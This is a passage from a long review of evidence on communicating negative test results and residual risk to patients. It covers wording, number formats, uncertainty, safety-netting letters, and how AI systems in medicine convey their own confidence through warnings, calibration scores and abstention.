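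The largest review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), covers 466 findings from 161 articles on how people respond to a single probability. Many of the studies measured reactions straight after reading, so they are better evidence of perceptions and intentions than of later behavior.

### Words or numbers

A doctor who writes "your risk is low" leaves the patient to decide what "low" means. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (2021) reviewed 33 studies of how people interpret such words. The average probability people assigned to "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, although European drug labels use the word for side effects that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 people.

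Adding numbers to verbal descriptions can make people's estimates of risk more accurate. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials on the side effects of treatment and found that common verbal descriptions led people to overestimate the risk. In an experiment on cancer treatment, *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read only words gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who read words with numbers, and the gap was widest for low risks. Words also influenced people's intentions, such as whether to take a drug, more than numbers did in eight of the ten findings that Ancker and colleagues compared.

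These results are a poor guide to how patients read a reassuring label. They seem to suggest that vague words alarm people rather than falsely reassure them, but they come from research on side effects. The phrase "a rare side effect" names a harm, whereas "negative" and "normal" imply that the harm is absent.

People preferred to receive risk information as numbers, alone or with words, in 10 of the 12 samples in the 2021 review. In *Perspectives, preferences and needs regarding early prediction of preeclampsia*, Dutch women discussed a test for this dangerous complication of pregnancy, and one said that hearing only "high or low-risk" would not be enough for her. Opinions were more divided in the bowel screening focus groups in *Personalised colorectal cancer screening strategies*, where some participants wanted their exact test value and others wanted only their risk group and the date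 of their next invitation. A letter can serve both groups by starting with the next step and giving the number below it.

### Why "negative" sounds like "no"

A "negative" result means that a measurement fell on one side of a cut-off, but to a patient who has been wondering whether they have cancer, it sounds like a no. Because the only other possible result is "positive", the word doesn't show how close the measurement came to the cut-off, as with CA125. "Normal" and "all clear" go further because they seem to describe the person's health instead of one measurement. Patients who trust the service have little reason to doubt that the result is right for them, and the bowel cancer patients who were interviewed readily accepted an all-clear.

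*Psychological costs of inadequate cervical smear test results* describes a postal survey in which almost a quarter of women with a normal smear wrongly believed that they definitely did not have cervical cancer. The survey did not compare different wordings, but some experiments have. In one that Ancker and colleagues rate as highly credible, adding "normal" or "positive" to a test result strengthened the reaction that the label suggested, affecting both how likely people thought the disease was and how they felt about it.

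Naming a test for a conclusion about the person ("immunity") rather than for what the laboratory measured ("antibody") can lead more people to think they have no risk. *'Immunity Passports' for SARS-CoV-2* (2020) asked 1,204 people what a result showing past infection with the coronavirus would mean for their future risk. The description said that the risk would be lower. Some participants read about an "immunity" test, certificate or passport, and others about an "antibody" one. In the "immunity" groups, 115 of 601 people (19%) thought they would have no risk, compared with 59 of 603 (10%) in the "antibody" groups.

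People's answers also depended on how they were asked about their risk. Across all the groups, 174 people chose "no risk" from a list, but only 60 gave their risk as exactly 0% when asked for a number. Some people who say they have no risk may therefore mean a very small one. Saying "no risk" matters less if people would still act on a new symptom, which the experiment could not test.

In March 2021, researchers showed each of 1,200 British adults one of eight versions of a negative coronavirus test result, which differed in what they said about the remaining risk and the need to keep taking precautions. NIHR (2024), England's public funder of health research, reports that the findings led the NHS to change the text it sent to everyone in England who received a negative rapid test result through its tracing service. NIHR says the new text probably improved people's perception of their remaining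 risk, but this does not show that it changed their behaviour.

*Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests* (Li, Kalra and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 226 Australian adults to read the manufacturer's accuracy figures, figures from an independent study in plain language with pictures, or no figures. In the independent study, the test detected only 52% of infections. Participants then imagined having a sore throat and a negative test two days after a dinner party at which three people had been infected. Among those who had read the plain version, 63% said they would stay at home, compared with 49% of those who had read no figures. This difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 2 points fewer to 30 points more.

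Staying at home was sensible advice, because if half of the people in that situation are infected, someone who tests negative on this test still has about a one in three chance of being infected. (The paper gives 25%, but its error rates imply 32%.) The plain version clearly improved understanding of specificity, which matters most for interpreting a positive result. The improvement for sensitivity, which people need to interpret a negative result, was smaller and less certain (p = 0.08).

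The little evidence there is does not suggest that mentioning the residual risk frightens people who are well, though hospitals may worry that it will. In one study in the review by Ancker and colleagues, adding a probability to a genetic test result labelled "screen negative" made no difference to anxiety or worry.

### Absolute and relative risk

A message can report how far a result lowers the risk or how much risk remains. A low-risk result on Test A lowers the estimated risk by roughly three quarters in both the general population and the specialist clinic, but the remaining risk is about 2 in 1,000 in the general population and 53 in 1,000 in the clinic. A letter that says only "this result cuts your risk by three quarters" would reassure patients in both places equally.

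*Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* cites a 2011 review by Akl and colleagues, which found that people tend to judge a relative reduction in risk to be larger than the same change in absolute terms, and find it more persuasive. That research mostly concerns the benefits of treatment, but a negative test result can also be presented as a reduction in risk. Giving patients their absolute risk before and after the test conveys the same information as the percentage reduction, and also lets them see whether the remaining risk is worth acting on.

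A similar problem arises when a letter gives only the negative predictive value. "Of 1,000 people with this result, 993 do not have cancer" and "7 do" describe the same risk. Ancker and colleagues compared eight findings on this choice. In four, people judged a harm more likely when told the chance of it happening than when told the chance of avoiding it. The other four showed no difference. If the letter gives both numbers, its writer doesn't have to choose which way to influence the reader.

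### Frequencies, percentages and "1 in X"

Many guides advise replacing percentages with natural frequencies such as "7 in 1,000". *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, says people consistently find natural frequencies easier to understand. But for a single probability, Ancker and colleagues report that none of five comparisons found a significant difference in how likely people thought the event was. Their companion paper, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, found conflicting results for understanding and recall.

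The disagreement comes partly from how people define "natural frequencies". Ancker and colleagues use the term only for a chain of counts from one group of people, like the 10,000 people who took test A. Such chains help readers work out what a test result means, and *Beyond Fracture Probability* notes that even children can use them to do this. They help less when patients are given the answer already worked out.

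Another advantage of "7 in 1,000" is that it prompts the writer to say 7 in 1,000 of whom. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for writers of decision aids, recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which leaves out both the group and the period. But a percentage can include them too, and according to the guide, "every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes" is just as clear.

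People tend to find a risk of "1 in 140" larger and more worrying than "7 in 1,000", though the two are about the same. Sixteen findings in the review show this effect and six do not. In two of the three studies that measured intentions, people were also more inclined to act. A clinic could use this format to make patients take residual risk seriously, but it would exaggerate the risk for everyone else with the same result. The format also makes risks harder to compare, because a reader has to notice that 1 in 400 is less than 1 in 140.

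In an experiment on cancer risk, people remembered whole numbers best, and each added decimal place, up to three, made recall worse. They also trusted a percentage most when it had no more than one decimal place. "About 7 in 1,000" is therefore better than "0.71%", which also suggests a precision that few models have.

### Pictures

An icon array shows a group of figures with the affected ones in colour. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a risk looks larger than it does in numbers when a picture shows only the affected people, and usually looks smaller when it shows the whole group. Adding a picture of the whole group to a frequency such as "4 in 100" did not change how likely the event seemed or how people felt about it.

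Evidence is mixed on whether pictures help people understand a number they already have. Two of five findings showed an improvement, two showed no difference, and one showed that people remembered less. People remembered human figures better than blocks. Animation and interactive features generally did not change how people perceived the risk.

Low risks are hard to show in pictures. A picture of 100 people can't show a risk of 7 in 1,000, because less than one person would be coloured in. A picture of 1,000 people can, but in one experiment, pictures of larger groups made people worry more about two rare side effects, though not about two more common ones. Pictures are most useful for patients who find numbers difficult, and clinics should check that the picture matches the number in the text.

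### The period and the average person

The 35-year-old smoker in the earlier example had a risk of 2% over ten years but 36% by the age of 75, so the choice of period changes how large the risk looks. In one experiment, people who saw a lifetime risk of cardiovascular disease thought the disease was much more likely than people who saw a ten-year risk did. The lifetime figure was also larger, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the longer period from the effect of the larger number.

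Another way to convey long-term risk is "heart age", the age at which a typical person would have the same risk. People remembered their heart age better than percentages two weeks later. Heart age raised perceived risk in two findings and made no difference in two others. One study found that it affected intentions more than a percentage did, and another found no difference. Clinicians could use heart age to warn a young smoker that a low ten-year score is no reason to carry on smoking, but different calculators give different ages for the same person.

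When a test checks for a disease the patient may already have, the patient also needs to know how long the result stays useful. This may be a few hours for a chest pain score, or until the next kit is due for a bowel screen.

Telling patients how their risk compares with the average person's is riskier. Seven of 15 findings in the review showed some effect on how people saw their risk, and several showed that learning of an above-average risk made it seem larger. The comparison did not help people answer questions about their own risk, and three studies found no effect on intentions. "Lower than average for your age" could also mislead an older man, because his ten-year risk of heart disease can be above the treatment threshold even if he is healthier than most men his age.

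### Chance and doubt

If 7 in 1,000 people with a certain result have cancer, nobody can tell which seven they are. This uncertainty comes from chance and remains even if the figure is exactly right. The figure may also be wrong, perhaps 3 or 15 instead of 7, and better data would reduce that doubt. A patient can't do much about chance except watch for symptoms, but doubt about the figure may be a reason to ask for another test.

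Telling people that chance affects what happens to them seems to make little difference. In three findings from the review, explanations such as "we cannot predict the future of any one person" did not change how likely the event seemed or how people felt about it. Perhaps people already understand from the number that the outcome is uncertain.

Uncertainty about a risk is harder to express than the risk itself. People have more trouble answering questions about a risk given as a range, such as "3 to 15 in 1,000", than as a single figure, although the evidence for this is weak. Of a dozen findings on ranges and similar displays, five showed an increase in perceived risk or worry, and the others showed no effect. In one experiment, only a wide range made the event seem more likely. A little extra concern is not necessarily bad for someone with a low result, because a wide range means their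 risk is less certain than the single figure suggests.

#### Trust

Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five large studies, one of them on the BBC News website, about topics such as immigration and global warming. People noticed uncertainty when the message gave a numerical range or said explicitly that the figure could be higher or lower, but not when it only used a word such as "estimated" or "about". Trust in the numbers fell slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a range.

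Later results are less consistent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) cites studies that found no effect on trust. It also cites one in which most participants saw a range as a sign of honesty, but a small group saw it as a sign of dishonesty. In another study, people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

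The evidence closest to medicine is less encouraging than the evidence from national statistics, which differ from a personal medical result. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) describes small focus groups in which women looked at a graph of how much mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer. The range around the estimate confused women in the less educated groups and lowered their trust in the information. Women in the more educated groups were more accepting of the range and generally wanted patients to see it.

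A clinic therefore needs a reason to include a range, and the best reason is that the range would change the advice. If the risk is between 3 and 15 in 1,000 and the threshold for acting is 30 in 1,000, the patient should wait either way. If the range runs from 3 to 60, the patient needs to know, because a further test could show whether the risk is above the threshold. Adding "about" to the number is honest, but van der Bles and colleagues' results suggest that patients won't read it as a warning.

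#### Ambiguity aversion

Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. If the prize is for drawing a red ball, most people choose the first urn, and they still choose it if the prize is for drawing a black one. They can't think the second urn has fewer than 50 balls of each colour, so they must dislike not knowing the odds, which is called ambiguity aversion. In medicine, it would make a risk of "1%, but possibly anywhere from 0.2% to 10%" more unwelcome than a firm 1%.

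Paul Han, a physician, has led much of the research on communicating uncertainty in health. Ancker and colleagues review two of his experiments on cancer risk. In one, showing the uncertainty around an estimate increased people's worry without making the cancer seem more likely. The other found no effect on worry or perceived risk, so the increase in worry is not reliable.

Ambiguity aversion could lead a patient with an uncertain low score to ask for a further test, which would reduce the risk of false reassurance. A patient who finds the subject unpleasant might instead avoid thinking about it and skip the next appointment. Evidence on choices is limited. Ancker and colleagues found only one study of whether showing uncertainty in a graph changed what people intended to do, and it found no difference.

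### Safety-netting

Safety-netting means telling a reassured patient which changes they should return for, and how soon. To do this well, the clinician names the symptoms, gives a date by which the current ones should have gone, and tells the patient whom to contact. The clinician should also explain that the result can be wrong, because otherwise a new symptom seems to contradict the test. "Come back if you are worried" includes none of this information, and it does not prompt the patients at greatest risk of false reassurance to return, because they are not worried.

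Patients do not always take in such advice. Barnett and colleagues interviewed bowel cancer patients and found that it had prompted one to see his doctor quickly. Others remembered it only when they thought more deeply about the screening materials during the interview.

Some patients never get any advice. *Can we do better?* describes interviews with people in the East of England who had bowel symptoms and did a stool test for their general practitioner. Many did not receive their results, and several assumed that hearing nothing meant the result was good. Some had no follow-up after a negative result even though their symptoms persisted. When a clinic contacts only people with positive results, a patient who hears nothing can't tell whether the test was negative or the sample was lost.

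A negative test also does not explain the symptom. In *Patient experiences and expectations of faecal immunochemical testing* (2025), some patients still wanted a colonoscopy after a negative stool test, particularly those with personal or family experience of cancer. They had come for an explanation as well as reassurance. In the earlier review of people told they did not have cancer, delays were longer when the doctor had not explained the next steps. A doctor who says "we don't yet know what is causing this, and here is what we will do next" gives the patient a reason to return even if they don't become more worried.

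Even good advice about when to return can't help with a disease that causes no symptoms until it is advanced. It is also hard to follow for someone whose ordinary symptoms resemble the warning signs, as those of irritable bowel syndrome do. It makes the patient responsible for catching the test's mistakes, and patients who felt dismissed at the first visit may not want to go back. For them, an appointment the clinic has already booked is better than an invitation to call.

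### When the AI and the radiologist disagree

Patients increasingly see AI findings next to a doctor's, and the two can differ. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a lung cancer screening scan. Each read one of four versions of the result, both as a written report and as a transcript of a follow-up conversation, then chose between another scan in six months and an immediate, more detailed scan.

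| Version | AI's estimate of cancer risk | Radiologist's estimate | Radiologist's advice | Chose what the radiologist advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist only | – | 1–2% | Scan in six months | 63.0% |
| Both agreed | 1–2% | 1–2% | Scan in six months | 63.3% |
| AI more concerned | 5–15% | 1–2% | Scan in six months | 47.9% |
| Radiologist more concerned | 1–2% | 5–15% | Detailed scan now | 64.5% |

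A warning from the AI weakened a radiologist's reassurance, but agreement from the AI did not strengthen it. Reassurance from the AI did not weaken a radiologist's warning. When the AI's assessment was more worrying than the radiologist's, participants also rated the radiologist lower and were less willing to recommend that radiologist to family and friends.

The drop from 63% to 48% may have been a reasonable response by patients. Someone who learns that a second reader put their risk at 5% to 15% has reason to think it is higher than 1% to 2%. How much higher depends on how often each reader is right in such cases. The written report did not explain why the readers disagreed.

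Even without AI, more than a third of participants chose the immediate scan after a report that called the nodule "probably benign". People's general attitudes to medicine explain part of this. About 40% of the sample preferred active care, and they agreed less than others with a radiologist who was less concerned than the AI. The 19% who preferred to avoid treatment agreed less with a radiologist who was more concerned than the AI. But when the radiologist was less concerned than the AI, they were not significantly more likely to agree than people with neither preference.

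The participants were members of the public responding to an imaginary scan, so real patients may react differently. If they react the same way, radiologists may order more tests to avoid contradicting the AI, which would catch some cancers and send many healthy people for scans. Madanay and colleagues leave the question of how doctors should explain a disagreement to future research. Doctors could sensibly start by giving both readings (here a 7 mm nodule and a 9 mm one), then explaining why the radiologist disagrees with the AI and whether an earlier repeat scan would settle it.

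### One result, written twice

Suppose a 58-year-old man has had loose stools for a month. His general practitioner uses software that combines a stool test, a blood test and his age. Before the tests, his chance of having bowel cancer was 20 in 1,000, and the result lowers it to 4 in 1,000. A bad letter might read:

> Good news! Your bowel cancer assessment is negative and everything looks normal. The assessment is 99.6% accurate and shows that your risk is 80% lower. You do not need to do anything further. Please contact us if you have any concerns.

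The 99.6% is the negative predictive value, not the share of cancers that the assessment finds. "Everything looks normal" is untrue of a man who still has loose stools, and the letter gives him no date and no symptom to watch for. A better one might read:

> Your tests on 3 March found no sign of bowel cancer. This makes bowel cancer unlikely, but the tests miss some cancers. Of 1,000 people with symptoms like yours and the same result, about 4 have bowel cancer and about 996 do not. Before the tests, your chance was about 20 in 1,000. We do not yet know what is causing your loose stools. Dr Shah will phone you on 14 April to ask whether they have stopped and to decide what to do if they have not. If you see blood in your stools, lose weight without trying or feel a lump in your tummy, phone us the same day instead of waiting for that call. If you have severe tummy pain and keep vomiting,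 go to the emergency department. These tests looked only for bowel cancer, so please still do your next screening kit when it arrives.

The letter gives no range. If the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 8 in 1,000, a range would make the letter harder to read without changing the advice, because even 8 is far below the 30 in 1,000 at which NICE recommends urgent referral. If the figure could be as high as 50, the letter should include that figure and offer a further test. The phone call is for patients who stop reading after the first paragraph and for those who would be too embarrassed to ring the surgery again.

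## How an AI system should express confidence

Besides telling a patient how likely a disease is, an AI system can convey how likely its own answer is to be wrong, through a standing warning, a figure beside each answer, an explanation, the wording of the answer, or a refusal to answer. To reduce false reassurance, any of these has to make people doubt wrong answers more than right ones. A warning that makes people equally wary of both will send some ill people to a doctor, along with many healthy ones.

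### Disclaimers and warnings

Chatbots commonly display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 500 American adults to test whether fuller warnings work better. A control group of 116 saw only the usual line. The other 384 first read cards that each named a risk, gave an example of a bad answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. Some groups read about general AI risks and others about risks specific to health, and some also read why language models make such mistakes. Everyone then looked at the same five chatbot conversations about health.

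On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.13 in the control group and 2.73 among people who had read the cards (d = -0.45, a little under half a standard deviation). The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. But the cards did not make people surer about when to rely on a chatbot. Their confidence averaged 3.85, compared with 3.97 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

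The loss of certainty among people who knew least about language models may have been an improvement. In the control group, these people trusted the models most and felt most certain of their own judgement, and the cards brought them closer to the better informed. We can't tell from the experiment whether this was an improvement, because it measured how people felt and not whether they relied on the chatbot in the right cases. In their comments, many participants concluded that they should verify important information, but few said what they would check or how, which may be one reason the cards gave them little practical help.

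A warning may have to be blunt to change what people do. In laboratory experiments, volunteers with no medical training searched mammograms for cancers while software drew red boxes around suspicious areas. In the first experiment, a warning that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer made no difference. In the second, some volunteers read a warning that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored. They missed fewer cancers when a box was in the wrong place than volunteers who had read praise of the software, and did just as well when the box was in the right place.

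Even the blunt warning did not help when the software drew no box, which is how a low result usually appears to a radiologist. In the third experiment, where the share of images with a cancer was cut from 50% to 10%, the warning reduced false alarms but no longer reduced missed cancers. In real screening the share is below 1%. A hospital that has bought detection software is also unlikely to tell its radiologists to ignore it. Milder messages have not worked well with professionals. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for sonographers, clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

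The evidence on ordinary disclaimers is weaker. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports a survey in which 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, judged 15 short chatbot answers. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer, and from 41% to almost 90% for answers without one. The answers differed in many other ways, so the survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer, but their content seems to have mattered far more. People mostly recognised blatantly bad advice, such as a claim that heartburn is never dangerous. But 36% judged an answer accurate when it attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration. Disclaimers are most needed for that kind of plausible reassurance, and the survey gives little reason to think they would be enough.

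### A figure or a light beside each answer

Unlike a standing warning, a confidence figure can vary from one answer to the next. In principle, this lets people rely on the AI when it is likely to be right and look harder when it is not. Few studies have tested this in medicine. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, describes one study in which a certainty display improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, although they did worse when the AI conveyed high certainty.

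Research in other fields is also mixed. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that showing a model's confidence helped people adjust their trust but was not enough to improve the decisions people and the model made together. One likely reason is that when the AI's confidence is low, the decision falls to a person who may know less than the AI. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt surer of their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, and its certainty affected them more than whether its advice was right. By contrast, in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the confidence figure only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer.

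Specialists can also overlook the warning in an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with an AI that displayed these scores, and they agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses.

Numbers can do the most harm when they are wrong and the reader is inexperienced. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents in Turkey written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each came with the line "AI estimated malignancy risk", a percentage and a short interpretation. The researchers had made some of the percentages wrong by 33 to 80 points. These are the results for the cases with cancer:

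| Residents | Managed correctly with the right estimate | Managed correctly with an estimate that was too low |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced | 88% | 96% |

Each percentage rests on only about 25 answers, and the residents read descriptions instead of looking at images. The estimates they received were also of the patient's risk, not the model's confidence. Still, early-stage residents rated their trust in the wrong estimates at 3 out of 5 and followed many of them anyway, while advanced residents rated theirs at 1.

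In another design, the confidence signal comes from three other models that check a chatbot's answer. The doctor sees a green, amber or red light beside the answer, along with a figure for the chatbot's general accuracy. When the light is green, both it and the accuracy figure seem to give the doctor a reason to stop looking, so the most important measure is how often the light is green when the answer is wrong.

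Models tend to fail on the same cases. *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, found an average correlation of 0.46 between models, where 0 would mean no relation. Suppose that the chatbot and the three checking models each miss 20% of emergencies. If their errors were unrelated, all three checkers would repeat the chatbot's mistake in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the emergencies it missed. If their misses were as closely related as in *HalluCXR*, all three would repeat the mistake about 30% of the time, and the light would be green for those emergencies. The 30% estimate uses a beta-binomial model, in which some cases are harder than others for every system.

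The ChatGPT Health vignettes give an idea of which mistakes this check would miss. Given the symptoms alone, the other models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested mostly agreed with ChatGPT Health about the asthma patient, so a light based on their answers would probably have been green. None of them repeated its error on ketoacidosis when the message included test results, so the light would have been red. Checking one model against others can therefore correct a fault in one product, but it adds false confidence where the models share a weakness.

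### Explanations

An explanation is meant to let people check the AI's reasoning. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested one kind in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, a heatmap that colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first without the AI, then with its suggested category, and then with both the category and a heatmap. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists.

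| Timing of the wrong suggestion | Radiologists followed it without heatmaps | Radiologists followed it with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's own decision | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| After the radiologist's own decision | 33.9% | 17.2% |

According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the least experienced radiologists gained most from the heatmaps. When the advice came first, they followed wrong advice 41.7% of the time without heatmaps and 20.0% of the time with them. The session with heatmaps always came last, so some of the improvement may reflect practice. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a product in routine use would be, which may have kept the radiologists alert.

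The benefit may not extend to missed cancers, because a heatmap gives the radiologist no reason to look at a tumour the AI did not react to.

Written explanations look less promising. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation of it. The AI's answer made them more accurate. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate, and its effect did not clearly depend on whether the AI was right. The explanation therefore probably made people surer of the AI's mistakes as well as its correct answers. After seeing the AI's answer, people got only 49.8% of the questions right, although they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Many were already ignoring good advice, so a display that only made them more doubtful would not have helped.

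Explanations seem to work better when readers can check them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%. In the study of blood cells, the experts also read an explanation of why the AI was uncertain. This tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones, but five experts are too few to show how reliable the effect is.

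Patients can check whether a chatbot has the facts right, but they can seldom judge whether its conclusion follows from them. ChatGPT Health correctly said that the asthma patient could still speak in full sentences. The patient could have confirmed this, which would have made the advice to wait more convincing. An explanation of a low result would be more useful to patients if it gave the evidence against waiting as well as the evidence for it.

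### When a language model rates its own answer

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signs of a language model's confidence. The first is the probability the model assigns to each piece of text as it writes, which the user normally doesn't see. The second is a rating the model gives when asked, such as "80% sure". The third is how the answer reads, including phrases such as "it's probably" and refusals to answer. These signs can conflict, and most patients see only the third.

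Researchers usually ask a model to rate its confidence in a separate step, after it has answered. Boie, Reis and colleagues (*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, 2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical exams, then showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into bands by rating, found the gap in each band between the average rating and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps.

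| Model | Right answers | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 points |

The gap also varied by subject, averaging 4.1 points across the six models for questions about skin and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. Newer models have replaced most of these, but even a six-point gap would matter for reassurance. If a chatbot gives 98% confidence that a symptom can wait and the true figure is 92%, the chance that the advice is wrong is 8% instead of 2%.

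An AI system's confidence ratings can match its accuracy overall and still not be useful. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't show anyone which answers to doubt. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that two open models were strongly overconfident and that adjusting a single setting removed most of the calibration error. The paper still warns that a low calibration error doesn't mean the confidence ratings are informative.

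*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) found this problem with photographs patients took of their own skin. On the strictest measure, the best of three cheap or mid-priced models agreed with a panel of dermatologists about as often as another dermatologist did. But the models' ratings, from one to five, barely tracked how difficult a case was, and Dolphin and Knowles consider them unsafe for deciding which patients a clinician should see.

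An AI system's confidence can also be wrong in the cases where people most need it to be right. A model described in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was generally too cautious, rating its confidence at 75% to 85% in conditions where it got every answer right. But in one type of ambiguous case, with competing signs of dementia and depression, it averaged 73% confidence and got only four of nine right. The overall average would hide this overconfidence. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested models that explain scan reports to patients and found that they made 88% of their most serious errors with high confidence.

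The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens can be a better guide to whether its answer is right than the confidence rating it gives. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, token probabilities predicted right answers more accurately than the ratings for every model, although the difference was small for the largest one, GPT-4o. A developer could use these probabilities to decide when to pass a case to a person. They are easy to read from a multiple-choice answer, but a long reply about a symptom contains many claims and has no single probability of being right.

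Training can improve a model's confidence ratings. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) describes a method that cut high-confidence wrong diagnoses from 17.4% to 3.1% of all answers, in repeated runs on 50 cases. Most developers have little incentive to try. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families. They also point out that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model that guesses with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than one that abstains.

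#### How people read hedges

Readers may not notice tentative wording meant to convey doubt. Denecke and Gabarron's participants rated how confident each chatbot answer sounded on a scale from one to seven. Among the accurate answers, the five written in a confident tone averaged 5.4 and the five written tentatively averaged 5.3. Among the inaccurate answers, the confident ones averaged 4.0 and the tentative ones 4.1. People seem to have rated an answer as confident when they thought it was right. Some participants did notice the hedges, and commented that words such as "probably" and "maybe" lowered their trust.

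The researchers did not check beforehand whether the two styles sounded different to readers, and everyone saw the answers in the same order. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three studies that varied how an AI expresses confidence. Boie and colleagues cite one experiment in which explicit statements of uncertainty made people rely less on a language model's answers. If a chatbot's advice depends on something it doesn't know, naming the missing fact is safer than adding "probably".

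### Declining to answer

Abstention means that the system gives no result and passes the case to a person. In the simplest version, it does this whenever its confidence is below a set minimum. *MedJev* (2026) describes a model that classifies medical images and was right in 62.3% of 36,286 test cases. When it answered only the 14.4% of cases in which it was most confident, it was right in 92.7% of them. This left about 31,000 cases unanswered, and the model would have been right in 57% of those. The 7% error rate in the answered cases would still be too high for many all-clears.

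The trade-off between reassuring more people and missing fewer emergencies is easier to judge in numbers of patients. Suppose that 10,000 people ask a chatbot about symptoms and 100 of them have an emergency. It sends 1,500 people for urgent care, including 65 of the emergencies, and would tell the other 8,500 to wait. It has low confidence in that advice for 1,000 people, including 20 emergencies; medium confidence for 2,500, including 10 emergencies; and high confidence for 5,000, including five. A nurse phones everyone the chatbot declines to reassure and, to keep the example simple, recognises every emergency.

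| Confidence needed to reassure | People reassured | Emergencies missed | Calls by the nurse | Extra calls per extra emergency found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 8,500 | 35 | 0 | – |
| Medium or high | 7,500 | 15 | 1,000 | 50 |
| High | 5,000 | 5 | 3,500 | 250 |
| No one reassured | 0 | 0 | 8,500 | 1,000 |

If missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary call, a nurse should phone patients whose risk is above about 1%. That includes the low-confidence group, whose risk is 2%, but not the medium-confidence group, whose risk is 0.4%. A service with few nurses might have to call fewer patients, and one whose nurses take a day to call back would lose some of the benefit.

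All of this depends on the system being less confident about people who are in danger. If its confidence were unrelated to danger, any 1,000 of the 8,500 people would include about four emergencies instead of 20, and the nurse would need about 240 calls to find each one. The chatbots in Weilnhammer and colleagues' psychiatric study were highly confident about every emergency they under-triaged, so a rule based on their confidence ratings would not have passed any of these people to a nurse.

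Users must be able to see when the system has abstained. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) suggests that a tool for clinicians should hide its recommendations when its confidence is low, which spares them from checking poor advice. But if the screen is empty both when the AI finds nothing and when it is unsure, a clinician may mistake an uncertain result for a negative one. A message such as "No assessment: a clinician needs to read this scan" avoids this confusion.

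#### Giving a range of answers

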